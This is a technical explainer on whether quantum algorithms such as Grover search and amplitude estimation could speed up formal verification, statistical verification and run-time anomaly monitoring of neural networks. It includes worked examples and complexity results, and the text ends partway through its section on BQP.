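# Can quantum computers help to verify or monitor neural networks?

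## What verifying and monitoring a neural network involves, and what a quantum computer offers

A neural network is a program whose behaviour comes from a large set of numbers, called weights, which a training procedure adjusts until the program does well on examples. Nobody writes down the network's rules, so engineers cannot read them to check what it will do in cases the examples did not cover. Engineers who need more assurance can try to verify the network, which means proving that its output satisfies a stated property for every input in a stated set. They can also monitor the network as it runs, checking its inputs, internal activations or outputs for signs of abnormal behaviour.

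Verification in particular can take an enormous amount of computing time. Quantum computers, which process information by the rules of quantum mechanics, can solve a few problems, such as factoring large numbers, in far fewer steps than any known method for an ordinary ("classical") computer. This has raised hopes that they could help with verification. In *Quantum Robustness Verification*, Franco, Wollschläger and colleagues (2022) described what they believed to be the first method for certifying neural networks with a quantum computer. They offered it as a proof of concept because the hardware could not compete with classical solvers. The networks in question run on classical computers. Proving properties of models that themselves run on quantum hardware, which is the aim of *Formal Verification of Variational Quantum Circuits* (Assolini, Marzari and colleagues, 2025), is a separate field.

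### The verification problem

Most of the research concerns local robustness. A network is locally robust at an input x, such as a photograph it classifies as a stop sign, if it assigns the same class to every input whose coordinates (here, pixel values) each lie within a chosen small number ε of those of x. These inputs form a box around x, and any of them that gets a different class is an adversarial example. The box contains far too many inputs to test one by one.

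A classifier computes one score per class and picks the highest, so Franco and colleagues state the task as minimising the original class's score minus a rival's score over all inputs in the box. If this margin stays positive for every rival, the network is robust at x. The activation function makes the minimisation hard. In a ReLU network, each neuron adds up its weighted inputs to get a number z, then passes on max(0, z). Without that step, the whole network would be linear and the minimum would be easy to find.

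A network with two inputs, two hidden neurons and two classes, A and B, is small enough to check by hand:

- z₁ = x₁ − x₂ and z₂ = x₁ + x₂
- h₁ = max(0, z₁) and h₂ = max(0, z₂)
- score of A = 2.5, score of B = h₁ + h₂

At the input (0, 0) class B scores 0, so the network answers A. Let ε = 1, so that x₁ and x₂ each range from −1 to 1. Does A win everywhere in that box? Both z₁ and z₂ can take any value from −2 to 2. A neuron like this, whose z can fall on either side of zero, is called unstable. (Had z₂ been x₁ + x₂ + 3, it would have stayed between 1 and 5, and its ReLU would have changed nothing.) Once the signs of z₁ and z₂ are fixed, B's score is a plain linear expression, which leaves four cases:

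| z₁ | z₂ | B's score | Its largest value | Smallest margin for A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| positive | positive | 2x₁ | 2 | 0.5 |
| positive | negative | x₁ − x₂ | 2 | 0.5 |
| negative | positive | x₁ + x₂ | 2 | 0.5 |
| negative | negative | 0 | 0 | 2.5 |

The margin is positive in all four cases, so the network is robust at (0, 0). Each additional unstable neuron can double the number of cases, so k unstable neurons give up to 2ᵏ cases, which is about 10¹⁵ for 50 neurons.

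Bounding B's score without splitting the problem into cases takes less computation. Each hidden neuron is at most 2, so B scores at most 4, which is too high to prove that B stays below A's 2.5. A tighter method bounds each ReLU from above by a straight line, here h ≤ (z + 2)/2. Adding the two bounds gives B ≤ x₁ + 2, so B is at most 3. This is still too high to prove robustness, even though the network is robust. The bound is loose because it allows hidden values that the network never produces. At the input (1, 0), the lines allow h₁ = h₂ = 1.5, while the true values are both 1.

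Modern verifiers combine the two ideas in a scheme called branch and bound. They compute a bound, and if it is too loose, they pick one unstable neuron, split the problem into its positive and negative halves, and bound each half again. *Adaptive Branch-and-Bound Tree Exploration for Neural Network Verification* (2025) describes this as the state of the art. In the example, suppose the verifier splits on z₁. In the negative half, h₁ is 0, so B scores at most 2 and the case closes without a split on z₂. The positive half still has a bound of 3 and needs the second split. This leaves three final cases instead of four. The saving is trivial here, but on a large network, closing one case early can remove billions of cases.

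### Complete, incomplete and statistical verification

A verifier can prove the property, find a counterexample, or return "unknown". A complete verifier, such as full branch and bound, always does one of the first two if it has enough time. An incomplete verifier stops after computing the bounds, so it sometimes has to return "unknown", but its proofs are just as valid. Complete verification can take exponentially long. *E-Globe* (2026) attributes this poor scaling to the fact that exact verification is NP-complete, a class of problems for which nobody knows a fast general method.

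Statistical verification draws inputs at random and estimates how often the property fails, rather than covering every input. *SAVER* (2024), a toolbox for this, frames the question as the probability that a random input produces an output in a safe set. If none of 3,000 independent samples fails, the failure rate is below about 0.1%, with 95% confidence. The method needs no access to the weights and, according to *Bounding the Black Box* (2026), scales to modern models with many parameters as long as the sampling is sound.

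Random sampling can miss rare failures. If we lower A's score in the small network from 2.5 to 1.99, B wins in a thin strip along the edge where x₁ is close to 1. The strip covers about 0.25% of the box, so a hundred random samples miss it 78% of the time. An attacker who adjusts the input to raise B's score finds it at once. How much a failure rate of one in 400 matters therefore depends on whether the inputs come from an opponent or from a natural source such as the weather.

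*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) compares 13 classical verifiers on hardware of equal cost. The problems range from image robustness to aircraft collision avoidance and the stability of controllers. The winner, α,β-CROWN, which runs branch and bound on a graphics chip, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track (94%), proving the property in 1,982 and finding a counterexample in 1,182. SuperSimple, a deliberately basic entry that searches for a counterexample and then tries an incomplete proof without splitting, settled 1,551.

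The number of neurons in a network is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. Difficulty depends on how many neurons are unstable inside the box and how quickly the bounds close the branches. Quantum verification is nonetheless often justified by the size of the network. *Ensuring trustworthiness of quantum AI*, a blog post from Fraunhofer IKS, a German research institute that works on such methods, puts the point where exact verification becomes intractable at a few hundred neurons. Yet 400 of the competition's main-track problems concerned image networks with 2.5 to 3.8 million parameters, and α,β-CROWN settled at least 191 of them, since it failed on only 209 problems in the whole track.

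Existing verifiers still fail on some problems. Kaulen trained six image classifiers so that their robustness would be provable, and gave α,β-CROWN 1,000 seconds for each of 60,000 properties. It ran out of time on 2,994 of them, or about 5%, and on one network it ran out of time on 14%. The largest network in the competition had 138 million parameters, far fewer than a modern language model, and the vision transformers had only two or three layers because their designers had shrunk them to make verification feasible. A faster method would therefore be useful, but only for networks much larger than a few hundred neurons.

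### Monitoring

A proof covers only the property that someone specified. Nobody has a specification that a verifier could take as input for much of what people want from a large network, such as honest answers from a chatbot. This is one reason to monitor the network while it runs. The *Report on NSF Workshop on Science of Safe AI* (2025) treats such run-time techniques as a complement to formal guarantees.

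Anomaly detection, a common form of monitoring, scores how far a data point lies from a body of normal data. Suppose a monitor records two activations inside a network while it handles ordinary inputs. Each activation has an average of 2 and a standard deviation of 0.5, and the two usually rise and fall together, with a correlation of 0.8. A new input then produces activations of 2.6 and 1.4. Each value is unremarkable on its own, at 1.2 standard deviations from its average, but the combination is unusual because one is above its average and the other is below.

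The Mahalanobis distance captures this by measuring distance in standard deviations after allowing for correlation. If u and v are the two deviations and ρ is the correlation, the squared distance is (u² − 2ρuv + v²)/(1 − ρ²). For u = 1.2 and v = −1.2, the squared distance is 14.4, so the distance is 3.8. The point (2.6, 2.6), whose values deviate by the same amounts but in the same direction, has a distance of only 1.3. An alarm set at 3 would flag the first point but not the second. If ordinary inputs follow a bell-shaped distribution, it would give a false alarm on about one in 90 of them.

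A high score is weak evidence by itself, because harmless novelty can raise it. A network can also misbehave while its activations look ordinary. Monitoring therefore differs from verification in that no amount of computing can turn a score into a proof.

The score also takes little computation. For an activation vector of length d, it needs a d × d table of correlations and about d² multiplications. At d = 4,096 that is about 17 million multiplications, which a graphics chip can do in well under a millisecond. Preparing the table takes on the order of d³ steps, about 70 billion, but this is done only once. The difficult part is choosing what to record and what to count as normal, and faster arithmetic helps little with that. A quantum monitor would therefore have to outperform the classical score on much larger data, or detect something that the classical score misses.

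### What a quantum computer does

An ordinary bit is 0 or 1. A quantum bit, or qubit, has an amplitude for 0 and an amplitude for 1, which are numbers that can be negative or complex. When both are nonzero, the qubit is in a superposition. Nobody can read the amplitudes directly. Measuring the qubit gives 0 or 1, each with a probability equal to the squared size of its amplitude, and leaves the qubit in the measured state. As Ronald de Wolf explains in the lecture notes *Quantum Computing* (2019), the information in the amplitudes is then gone. A register of n qubits has 2ⁿ amplitudes, one for every string of n bits.

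Unlike probabilities, amplitudes can cancel, which physicists call interference. The Hadamard gate, a basic operation on one qubit, turns 0 into an equal superposition in which both amplitudes are 1/√2. It turns 1 into the same superposition, but with a minus sign on the amplitude of 1. Applying the gate once to 0 and then measuring gives 0 or 1 with equal probability. Applying it twice before measuring always gives 0, because the two contributions to the amplitude of 1 are +½ and −½, which add up to zero.

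Verification shows why it is misleading to say that a quantum computer "tries all the answers at once", as popular accounts often do. Suppose each of the two input variables of the small network above can take 256 values. The network then has 65,536 possible inputs, which can be encoded in 16 qubits. Any classical computation has a reversible version that a quantum computer can run, so an engineer can build a circuit that takes an input and computes whether the network's class changes there. Such a circuit is called a coherent oracle when it evaluates the network on a superposition of inputs. Running it once on an equal superposition of all 65,536 inputs produces a state that contains every input paired with its answer.

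The measurement then yields one random input and the network's answer for it. If only one counterexample exists, the chance of seeing it is 1 in 65,536. Drawing an input at random and running the network on a laptop gives the same odds. In effect, the quantum computer has taken one sample for statistical verification, using a much more expensive machine. Scott Aaronson, a quantum computing researcher, makes the general point in Quanta Magazine's *What Makes Quantum Computing So Hard to Explain?* that anyone who only wants a random answer could have picked one without a quantum computer.

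To do better, an algorithm has to arrange interference so that contributions to wrong answers cancel and contributions to right answers add up, even though the right answers aren't known in advance. Grover's search algorithm does this for any yes-or-no circuit. The number of runs it needs grows as the square root of the number of inputs, which here means a few hundred runs instead of tens of thousands. Larger speedups, like the one for factoring, exploit special mathematical structure, and it is far from obvious whether a trained network has any.

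### What would count as real leverage

A quantum method is useful here if it outperforms the best classical method on an actual verification or monitoring task, counting the resources needed to load the data and run the hardware. People who build quantum computers hold themselves to much the same demanding standard. In *The Grand Challenge of Quantum Applications*, Babbush, King and colleagues (2025) at Google Quantum AI use "speedup" for how an algorithm's resource needs grow with the size of the problem, and reserve "advantage" for a computation that actually takes fewer resources than its classical competition. They divide the path from a new algorithm to a deployed application into five stages. They found that, apart from code-breaking and the simulation of quantum systems, getting from an abstract advantage to a practical problem remained a major unmet goal. They also found that no application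 had yet shown a conclusive advantage on a problem of real-world consequence.

Whether a quantum algorithm comes out ahead can depend on which classical method it is compared with. A quantum search over all 2ᵏ cases of a verification problem takes about 2^(k/2) steps, which is far fewer than brute force but more than branch and bound whenever pruning leaves fewer than 2^(k/2) cases. Classical verifiers also keep improving. Vibecheck, which Doug Webbe and Stanley Bak built in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code, came second in the 2026 competition, settling 3,108 problems to the winner's 3,164. *Roadblocks and Opportunities in Quantum Algorithms* (2025), a report from a US National Quantum Initiative workshop, calls establishing quantum advantage "an inherently adversarial problem". It recommends that separate groups develop the quantum and classical methods, because a quantum group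 has little motive to work hard on a classical method that would beat its own.

A count of steps also leaves out other factors that affect the running time. *When Does a Quantum Speedup Survive End-to-End?* (2026) lists loading the data, constructing the oracle, hidden constants and extracting the output among the factors that can change a comparison even when the core routine is fast. Suppose a quantum algorithm needs only √N steps where the classical one needs N, but each quantum step takes a million times longer, partly because of error correction. The two take equally long at N = 10¹², and the classical computer is faster for any smaller N.

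For monitoring, the main concern is the time needed to load the data. The normal activations are stored in classical memory, and reading all of them takes time proportional to their number, regardless of the computation that follows. *Evaluating the Potential of Quantum Machine Learning in Cybersecurity* (2025) accounts for this loading time in a framework for judging quantum advantage, which it applies to a classical anomaly detector for network intrusions.

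## Theorems about querying a network as a black box

The best-established results about quantum verification treat the network as a black box. An algorithm may submit inputs and look at the outputs, but it can't read the weights. These results count only the algorithm's queries and ignore the rest of its computation. This lets mathematicians prove how many queries a problem needs without unproven assumptions, which they can rarely do for running time. The black-box model leaves out the time that a coherent query takes and whatever an algorithm could learn from the weights.

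### Searching for a violating input

Lov Grover published his search algorithm in 1996, in *A fast quantum mechanical algorithm for database search*. Suppose a network has three free input bits, so eight possible inputs, and violates its specification on exactly one of them, 101. The search goes as follows:

1. Apply a Hadamard gate to each of three qubits. All eight inputs now have the same amplitude, 1/√8 or about 0.354.
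2. Run the coherent oracle in a way that flips the sign of the amplitude of every violating input. The amplitude of 101 becomes −0.354. A measurement at this point would still find 101 only one time in eight, because the sign doesn't affect the probability.
3. Reflect every amplitude about the average m of all eight, so that a becomes 2m − a. The negative amplitude has pulled the average down to 0.265. The seven safe inputs drop to 0.177, while 101 rises to 0.884.
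4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 the right number of times, then measure.

Step 2 uses an extra qubit. The oracle swaps that qubit's 0 and 1 when an input causes a violation. If the qubit starts in the superposition (0 − 1)/√2, the swap only multiplies it by −1, and the minus sign attaches to that input.

| Rounds | Amplitude of 101 | Amplitude of each safe input | Chance of measuring 101 |
|---|---|---|---|
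| 0 | 0.354 | 0.354 | 12.5% |
| 1 | 0.884 | 0.177 | 78.1% |
| 2 | 0.972 | −0.088 | 94.5% |
| 3 | 0.575 | −0.309 | 33.0% |

The third round lowers the probability of finding the violating input, because each round rotates the state by a fixed angle, first towards that input and then past it. With one violating input among N, the best number of rounds is about (π/4)√N, which is 201 for the 65,536 inputs of the earlier example. With M violating inputs, it is about (π/4)√(N/M). An engineer who doesn't know M can try increasing numbers of rounds, which increases the total number of rounds by only a constant factor.

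For a network with 60 free input bits, a classical black-box search may need all 2⁶⁰ queries, about 10¹⁸, while Grover's algorithm needs about 2³⁰, or a billion. But 60 bits is a small input. If an attacker can set each pixel of a 28 × 28 image to either of two values, there are 784 free bits, and the quantum search needs about 2³⁹² queries, or 10¹¹⁸. With the same number of queries, Grover's algorithm can search inputs with twice as many free bits as a classical search can. Branch and bound can handle images because it never enumerates the inputs.

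The search also can't prove that a network is safe. If it returns a violating input, one ordinary run of the network confirms the violation. If it returns a safe input, either the network is safe or the search missed a violation. If each search has at least an even chance of finding an existing violation, the chance that 30 searches all miss it is less than one in a billion. This guarantee is much stronger than one from random sampling, because it holds even if only one of 10¹⁸ inputs is bad. But it is still statistical, and it depends on the quantum hardware having worked correctly.

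### Why no black-box search beats the square root

Could a cleverer algorithm do better than √N? Bennett, Bernstein and colleagues (1996), in *Strengths and Weaknesses of Quantum Computing*, proved that none can.

As *NP-complete Problems and Physical Reality* describes it, the argument starts by running the algorithm on a database with no marked items, which here means a network with no violations. Each query spreads a total weight of 1 (the squared amplitudes) over the inputs, so the total after T queries is T. Since there are N inputs, at least one of them, y, has received a total weight of at most T/N.

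If we change the network so that it violates the specification only at y, the oracle's response changes only on the part of the state that queries y. If query t puts weight wₜ on y, the change shifts the state by at most 2√wₜ. The weights on y add up to at most T/N, so the T shifts add up to at most 2T/√N. To tell the safe network from the flawed one, the algorithm needs a shift of roughly constant size, so T has to grow at least as fast as √N.

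With 60 free bits and a million queries, the shift is at most 0.002. A bound that Bennett and colleagues use then implies that the probabilities of all the measurement results differ by less than 1% in total between the two networks, so the algorithm would behave almost identically on both. Its chance of success after k queries is about 4k²/N while k is small, compared with k/N for classical guessing. For a million queries, that is about 3 in a million for the quantum algorithm and 1 in a trillion for classical guessing.

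Bennett and colleagues prove that black-box queries alone cannot give a fast quantum algorithm for NP-complete problems, a class that includes exact verification of ReLU networks. They stress that their theorem does not rule out fast quantum algorithms that use other methods.

### Estimating how often a network fails

Statistical verification estimates the probability p that a random input makes the network fail. With n samples, the relative error is about 1/√(np) when p is small. Estimating a failure probability of 10⁻⁶ with a relative error of 10% therefore takes about 10⁸ samples, of which about 100 would be failures.

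Amplitude estimation, which Brassard and colleagues set out in *Quantum Amplitude Amplification and Estimation*, needs far fewer queries. It begins with a superposition in which each input's squared amplitude equals its probability, so the failing inputs together have an amplitude of √p. Let θ be the angle for which sin²θ = p. Each Grover round rotates the state by 2θ, so the rotation angle determines p. Phase estimation measures this angle by applying 1, 2, 4, 8 and more rounds, controlled by extra qubits, and letting the results interfere. In the version of the theorem in *Robust Quantum Algorithms with ε-Biased Oracles*, the error in θ after M rounds is at most π/M with a probability of at least 8/π², or about 81%.

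Amplitude estimation needs fewer runs than sampling because it measures √p instead of p. For p = 10⁻⁶, θ is about 0.001. A 10% error in p corresponds to a 5% error in θ, or 5 × 10⁻⁵, and the error bound π/M falls to that level at about 63,000 rounds. For a relative error r, sampling needs on the order of 1/(r²p) = 10⁸ runs and amplitude estimation 1/(r√p) = 10⁴, up to constants. A related routine, amplitude amplification, generalises Grover's search to any subroutine that succeeds with a small probability, as the survey *Quantum algorithms* (2023) explains. It would find a failing input after about 1,000 rounds, while sampling needs about a million tries.

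Two things limit the benefit. First, the quantum computer needs a circuit that prepares the distribution of inputs. This is easy for uniform random noise, but nobody has a formula for the distribution of images from a car's camera, and putting stored images into superposition takes extra resources. Second, classical computers can do better than plain sampling when failures are rare. Importance sampling draws more inputs from regions where failures are likely and corrects for the resulting bias. With a good guess about where the failures lie, it can need far fewer than 10⁸ runs.

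### Randomized smoothing

The most direct use of amplitude estimation is to speed up randomized smoothing, a robustness method that already treats the network as a black box. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) builds a smoothed classifier g from any classifier f. For an input x, g returns the class that f most often gives to copies of x with Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ added to every coordinate.

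Suppose f gives the top class with probability at least p_A and every other class with probability at most p_B. Cohen and colleagues proved that g's answer then stays the same under every change to x of Euclidean length less than

R = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)).

Here Φ⁻¹(p) is the point on the standard bell curve with a fraction p of the area to its left. For σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.99 and p_B = 0.01, Φ⁻¹(p_A) is 2.33 and Φ⁻¹(p_B) is −2.33, so R is 1.16. A change of length 1 can turn one pixel from black to white, or shift 100 pixels by 25 brightness levels each out of 255. The formula comes from the worst classifier that fits the measured probabilities. That classifier has a flat boundary between two classes, and R is how far the cloud of noisy copies has to move before half of it crosses the boundary.

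Nobody can compute p_A exactly for a neural network, so Cohen and colleagues estimated it by sampling. They used 100 noisy copies of each image to guess the top class and another 100,000 to put a lower bound on p_A, with at most a 0.1% chance of a wrong certificate. This took 110 seconds per image for a standard network on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. The certificate applies to g, not to the original network.

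Large radii require many samples. Even if the network assigns all 100,000 copies to the same class, the bound on p_A certifies a radius of only about 3.8σ. Certifying 5σ would take about 24 million copies, all assigned to the same class.

If p_A is 0.9, the 100,000 samples estimate it to within about 0.003 at 99.9% confidence. One run of amplitude estimation reaches the same precision with about 640 queries, but it is only 81% reliable. Taking the median of 21 runs raises the confidence to 99.9% and brings the total to about 13,500 queries, about a seventh of the number of samples. Constant factors make this total much larger than 316, the square root of 100,000. The saving grows with precision, because an estimate ten times as precise takes a hundred times as many samples but only ten times as many quantum queries.

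*Discrete Randomized Smoothing Meets Quantum Computing* (Wollschläger, Saxena and colleagues, 2024) gives such a routine for classical networks with binary inputs. The noise flips each bit with a fixed probability, and a circuit with a few gates per bit supplies the input distribution by preparing all the noisy copies in superposition. The algorithm repeats the estimation about 17 ln(1/δ) times, where δ is the allowed chance of error. For δ = 0.001 that is 118 repetitions, which would raise the total in the example above to about 76,000 queries and remove most of the saving.

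They tested the method by simulating a quantum computer. In one experiment, a network had to recognise handwritten 4s in 16 × 16 black-and-white images, with noise limited to a window of 17 pixels. At the numbers of queries they plotted, the quantum estimate had a larger error than classical sampling, but its error fell faster as the number of queries grew. From the slopes of the error plots, they calculated that the classical method needs about N^1.92 samples to match N quantum queries, close to the N² that theory predicts. The simulation used a table of each network's outputs on all the possible perturbations, rather than a quantum circuit for the network. A classical computer can calculate the exact answer from such a table, so the experiment confirms how the error scales but does not show whether the method would save time.

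Cohen and colleagues used Gaussian noise, which a quantum circuit has to round to a grid because a quantum register holds only finitely many values. Wollschläger and colleagues point out that an earlier quantum proposal gave a valid lower bound for the rounded problem, but not necessarily for the exact problem, which is the bound a certificate needs. Franco, Kempkes and colleagues (2024), in *Quadratic Advantage with Quantum Randomized Smoothing Applied to Time-Series Analysis*, also found a roughly quadratic saving in simulation, but the classifier they smoothed was itself a quantum circuit.

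### What a larger speedup would need

We can study whether other questions about a network allow more than a quadratic speedup by using a table with one entry for each of the N possible inputs. An entry is 1 if the network violates its specification on that input and 0 otherwise. Each query reads one entry, and a verification question is a yes-or-no question about the whole table, such as "does it contain a 1?"

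A total function is a question that has an answer for every possible table. Beals and colleagues proved in 1998 that if a quantum algorithm computes a total function with Q queries, a classical algorithm can do so with at most on the order of Q⁶ queries. An exponential speedup is therefore impossible for any total function. Aaronson, Ben-David and colleagues later lowered the sixth power to a fourth, which is essentially optimal because researchers have constructed a function that reaches it. Natural questions tend to allow smaller speedups. Deciding whether a violation exists allows a quadratic speedup. Deciding by an exact count whether the network fails on more than half of its inputs allows at most a constant-factor speedup, since *The Need for Structure in Quantum Speedups* (Aaronson and Ambainis, 2009) lists majority among the problems where quantum computers offer no greater advantage.

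Exponential speedups are possible when the table comes with a promise, a guarantee that it has some special form. For example, the core of the factoring algorithm finds the period of a sequence that is guaranteed to be periodic. Only a tiny fraction of all tables are periodic, and Aaronson and Ambainis wanted to show that large speedups always depend on such rare structure.

A quantum algorithm can need exponentially fewer queries than a classical one even when almost all tables satisfy the problem's promise. One example uses "hidden-pattern" tables, which encode valid inputs to Simon's problem, a relative of period finding. The task is to decide whether a table is hidden-pattern or differs from every hidden-pattern table in at least a tenth of its entries, given the promise that one of these is true. A quantum algorithm needs only about log N queries, while a classical one needs about √N.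 But Aaronson and Ambainis observed that a classical algorithm that always answers "no" is right on almost all tables, because hidden-pattern tables are so rare. They therefore asked whether a classical algorithm can match a quantum one on *most* tables.

They reduced this to a conjecture about polynomials. If a quantum algorithm makes T queries, its probability of answering "yes" is a polynomial p in the table's entries, with degree at most 2T and values between 0 and 1. The influence of entry i is the average of (p(X) − p(Xⁱ))² over random tables X, where Xⁱ is X with entry i flipped. The conjecture is that if p has low degree and varies appreciably from table to table, at least one entry has appreciable influence.

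Two examples show why this is plausible. If p equals the first entry, its variance is 1/4 and that entry has an influence of 1. If p is the average of all N entries, each entry has an influence of 1/N², but the variance is 1/(4N), so p is almost the same for nearly every table. The conjecture rules out a low-degree polynomial that varies a lot but depends only negligibly on each entry.

*A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* (Turturean, November 2026) shows that if p has degree d and variance at least v, some entry has an influence of at least (v/d)⁷. The best earlier bound for general polynomials shrank exponentially with d. Instances of a non-public Anthropic model found the proof, and the proof assistant Lean checked it.

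This gives a classical simulation that repeatedly queries the entry with the greatest influence and substitutes the answer into p. Once p is nearly constant, the simulation outputs p's average. The process ends because the influences of all the entries add up to at most 2T at the start, and each query reduces the expected remaining total by the influence of the entry it reads. As long as p still varies, the theorem guarantees that some entry has enough influence to make progress.

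Turturean's bound is (4T)⁸ε⁻¹⁴δ⁻⁸ classical queries for an accuracy of ε on all but a fraction δ of tables. This is polynomial, but for T = 10 and ε = δ = 0.1 it comes to about 7 × 10³⁴, far more than the 10¹⁸ entries in the table for a network with 60 free bits. Within days, *A short proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture via the completion framework* (Huffstutler, Miloschewsky and Podder, 2026) lowered the bound considerably. If a yes-or-no question is defined on half of all tables and a quantum algorithm answers it with Q queries, a classical algorithm can answer it correctly on 90% of those tables with about 400 × Q⁶ queries, times an unspecified constant. The theorem rules out a superpolynomial quantum advantage on most tables, but the sixth power still leaves room for an advantage much larger than Grover's.

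### Whether the theorem applies to trained networks

"Most tables" means most of the tables you could get by flipping a fair coin for every entry, and a trained network's table looks nothing like a random one. With 60 free bits there are 2^N possible tables, where N is about 10¹⁸. A network with a trillion 32-bit weights has at most 2^(3.2 × 10¹³) different settings, so it can produce only a tiny fraction of those tables. Every network that anyone could train with that design might therefore be among the exceptions.

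The theorem also applies to some tables with few violations, which are more realistic than tables made with a fair coin. Two months before Turturean's proof, *Distributional Variants of the Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture* (Girish, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) showed that the conjecture is equivalent to versions with a biased coin or a fixed share of 1s, so the proof settles those versions too. The bias must stay fixed as the table grows, however, so the result covers networks that fail on 0.1% of their inputs but not networks that fail on a handful out of 10¹⁸. The failures would also have to be randomly placed, and a real network's failures tend to cluster.

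Another approach is to make the set of exceptions much smaller. *Quantum Speedups Require Structure or Depth* (Blanc, Docter and colleagues, August 2026) considers parallel quantum algorithms, which send their queries in d rounds, many at a time. It shows that a classical algorithm can simulate t such queries on most tables with t^O(d²) classical queries. An exponential speedup on random tables would therefore have required the number of rounds to grow polynomially with t, which is hard on quantum hardware. Turturean's theorem has since ruled out such a speedup for yes-or-no questions, whatever the number of rounds. The August bound is still stronger in how it depends on δ. For a fixed number of rounds, it grows with a power of log(1/δ) instead of a power of 1/δ, so a classical simulation can cover all but a tiny fraction of tables with few extra queries. But guaranteeing that the simulation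 covers the trained networks would require log(1/δ) to be about as large as the table itself, and the bound would then exceed the number of queries needed to read every entry.

The theorem also does not cover search problems, where the answer is an object instead of a yes or no. In *Proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture*, an exposition of Turturean's argument, Blanc, Docter and colleagues (2026) note that the corresponding statement for search is false. Yamakawa and Zhandry constructed a search problem on random tables that a quantum algorithm can solve with polynomially many queries, while a classical algorithm needs exponentially many. Finding a single violating input does not allow an exponential speedup, because the square-root limit of Bennett and colleagues applies to it directly.

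Aaronson (2026), in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)*, wrote that the proof excludes only a kind of speedup that most experts already thought did not exist, and that it does not affect factoring, where the table is periodic. He was replying to some commentators who took the proof to mean the end of quantum advantage in general. His reasoning also applies to neural networks. A ReLU network can compute anything a Boolean circuit can, so an engineer could build one whose table hides a period, and a quantum computer could find that period exponentially faster than any classical black-box method.

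Networks trained on ordinary data usually assign nearby inputs to the same class, and ReLU networks are also piecewise linear. The known exponential speedups in the black-box model use periods, hidden symmetries or correlations with a Fourier transform, and none uses either of these properties. Classical verifiers do use piecewise linearity, but they do so by reading the weights.

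## Complexity results for algorithms that read the weights

An algorithm that reads the weights can reason about many inputs at once, so the square-root limit on black-box search does not apply to it. The theory of such algorithms is less complete. For example, nobody has proved that verifying a ReLU network takes more than polynomial time (a number of steps bounded by a fixed power of the problem's size). Most known results about verification show that a fast method for one problem would give a fast method for another.

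### Why verification is NP-complete

NP is the class of yes-or-no questions for which every "yes" has a short proof that a computer can check in polynomial time. "Does this network violate its specification?" is such a question, because an input that causes a violation proves the answer is "yes". The NP-complete problems are the hardest in the class, in the sense that a polynomial-time algorithm for any one of them would give one for every problem in NP. The standard example is 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some assignment of true and false to the variables satisfies every clause in a list of clauses like "x₁ or x₂ or not x₃".

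Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, showed how to turn any 3-SAT formula into a ReLU network. A slightly simplified version works like this:

- Each variable becomes an input, with 1 for true and 0 for false. "Not x₃" becomes 1 − x₃.
- Each clause becomes one hidden neuron, which subtracts the clause's three terms from 1 and applies the ReLU. The clause above gives h = max(0, 1 − x₁ − x₂ − (1 − x₃)) = max(0, x₃ − x₁ − x₂). This is 1 for the single assignment that breaks the clause (x₁ and x₂ false, x₃ true) and 0 for the other seven.
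- The output adds up the hidden neurons, so it equals the number of broken clauses.

An input violates the specification "the output is never 0" exactly when it satisfies every clause, so a fast algorithm for finding violating inputs would also solve 3-SAT quickly. The ReLU is essential because without it, a clause with two true terms would contribute −1 and could cancel out an unsatisfied one.

The construction also has to keep the inputs at 0 or 1. If every input is ½, the terms of every clause add up to 1.5 and the output is 0, whether or not the formula has a solution. Katz and colleagues tried to exclude such values by computing max(0, ε − x) + max(0, x − 1 + ε) for each input and requiring a result between 0 and ε. But x = ½ gives 0, which passes. *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks* (Sälzer and Lange, 2022) repaired the construction. Requiring max(0, ½ − x) + max(0, x − ½) = ½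 works, because this holds only at 0 and 1.

Sälzer and Lange also fixed a gap in the other half of the proof, which shows that verification is in NP. The original proof used a violating input as the certificate. Such an input is a list of real numbers, and the proof did not rule out that they might take too many digits to write down. Sälzer and Lange instead used a list of which ReLUs are on and which are off. Given that list, the rest of the problem is a linear program, which can be solved in polynomial time. The same argument shows that verification takes polynomial time if the number of ReLUs stays below a fixed limit, so the hardness comes from the growing number of on-off patterns.

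Even very simple networks are hard to verify. Sälzer and Lange proved NP-hardness for networks with one hidden layer and one output. *Complexity of Injectivity and Verification of ReLU Neural Networks* (2024) extended the result to specifications that only require the output to stay below a threshold. That theorem is about coNP rather than NP because it concerns whether the network is safe, a question for which a "no" answer has a short proof.

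All of these theorems concern the worst case, and a trained network need not contain a hard 3-SAT formula. Katz and colleagues verified aircraft collision-avoidance networks with 300 ReLUs, and their solver never nested its splits anywhere near 300 deep. The hard cases do not depend on finely tuned weights, however. *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy* (2026) shows that they survive a little random noise. Having few inputs does help. *Exact and Asymptotically Complete Robust Verification of Neural Networks via Ising Solvers* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) proves that its solver needs only polynomially many iterations on shallow networks with a fixed number of inputs. The exponent grows with the number of inputs, so the bound is of little use for images.

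Counting the violating inputs is harder still. In *The #DNN-Verification Problem*, Marzari, Corsi and colleagues (2023) showed that it is #P-complete, which means as hard as counting the solutions of any problem in NP. An exact count shows whether any violation exists, whereas a single violating input proves only that there is at least one, and nobody knows a general way to give a short proof of the exact count. Counting can be hard even when finding a solution is easy. If every clause in a satisfiability problem has two terms instead of three, a computer can find a solution in polynomial time, but counting the solutions is still #P-complete. The count matters because dividing it by the number of possible inputs gives the exact failure rate under uniform sampling. Marzari and colleagues compute an approximation instead, as users of amplitude estimation do.

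### NP-complete problems on a quantum computer

BQP is the class of yes-or-no problems that a quantum computer can solve in polynomial time with at most a one-in-three chance of error on any input. The one-third is arbitrary, because repeating the computation and taking a majority vote can make the chance of error as small as we like. BQP contains factoring and every problem in P, the class of problems that a classical computer can solve in polynomial time.

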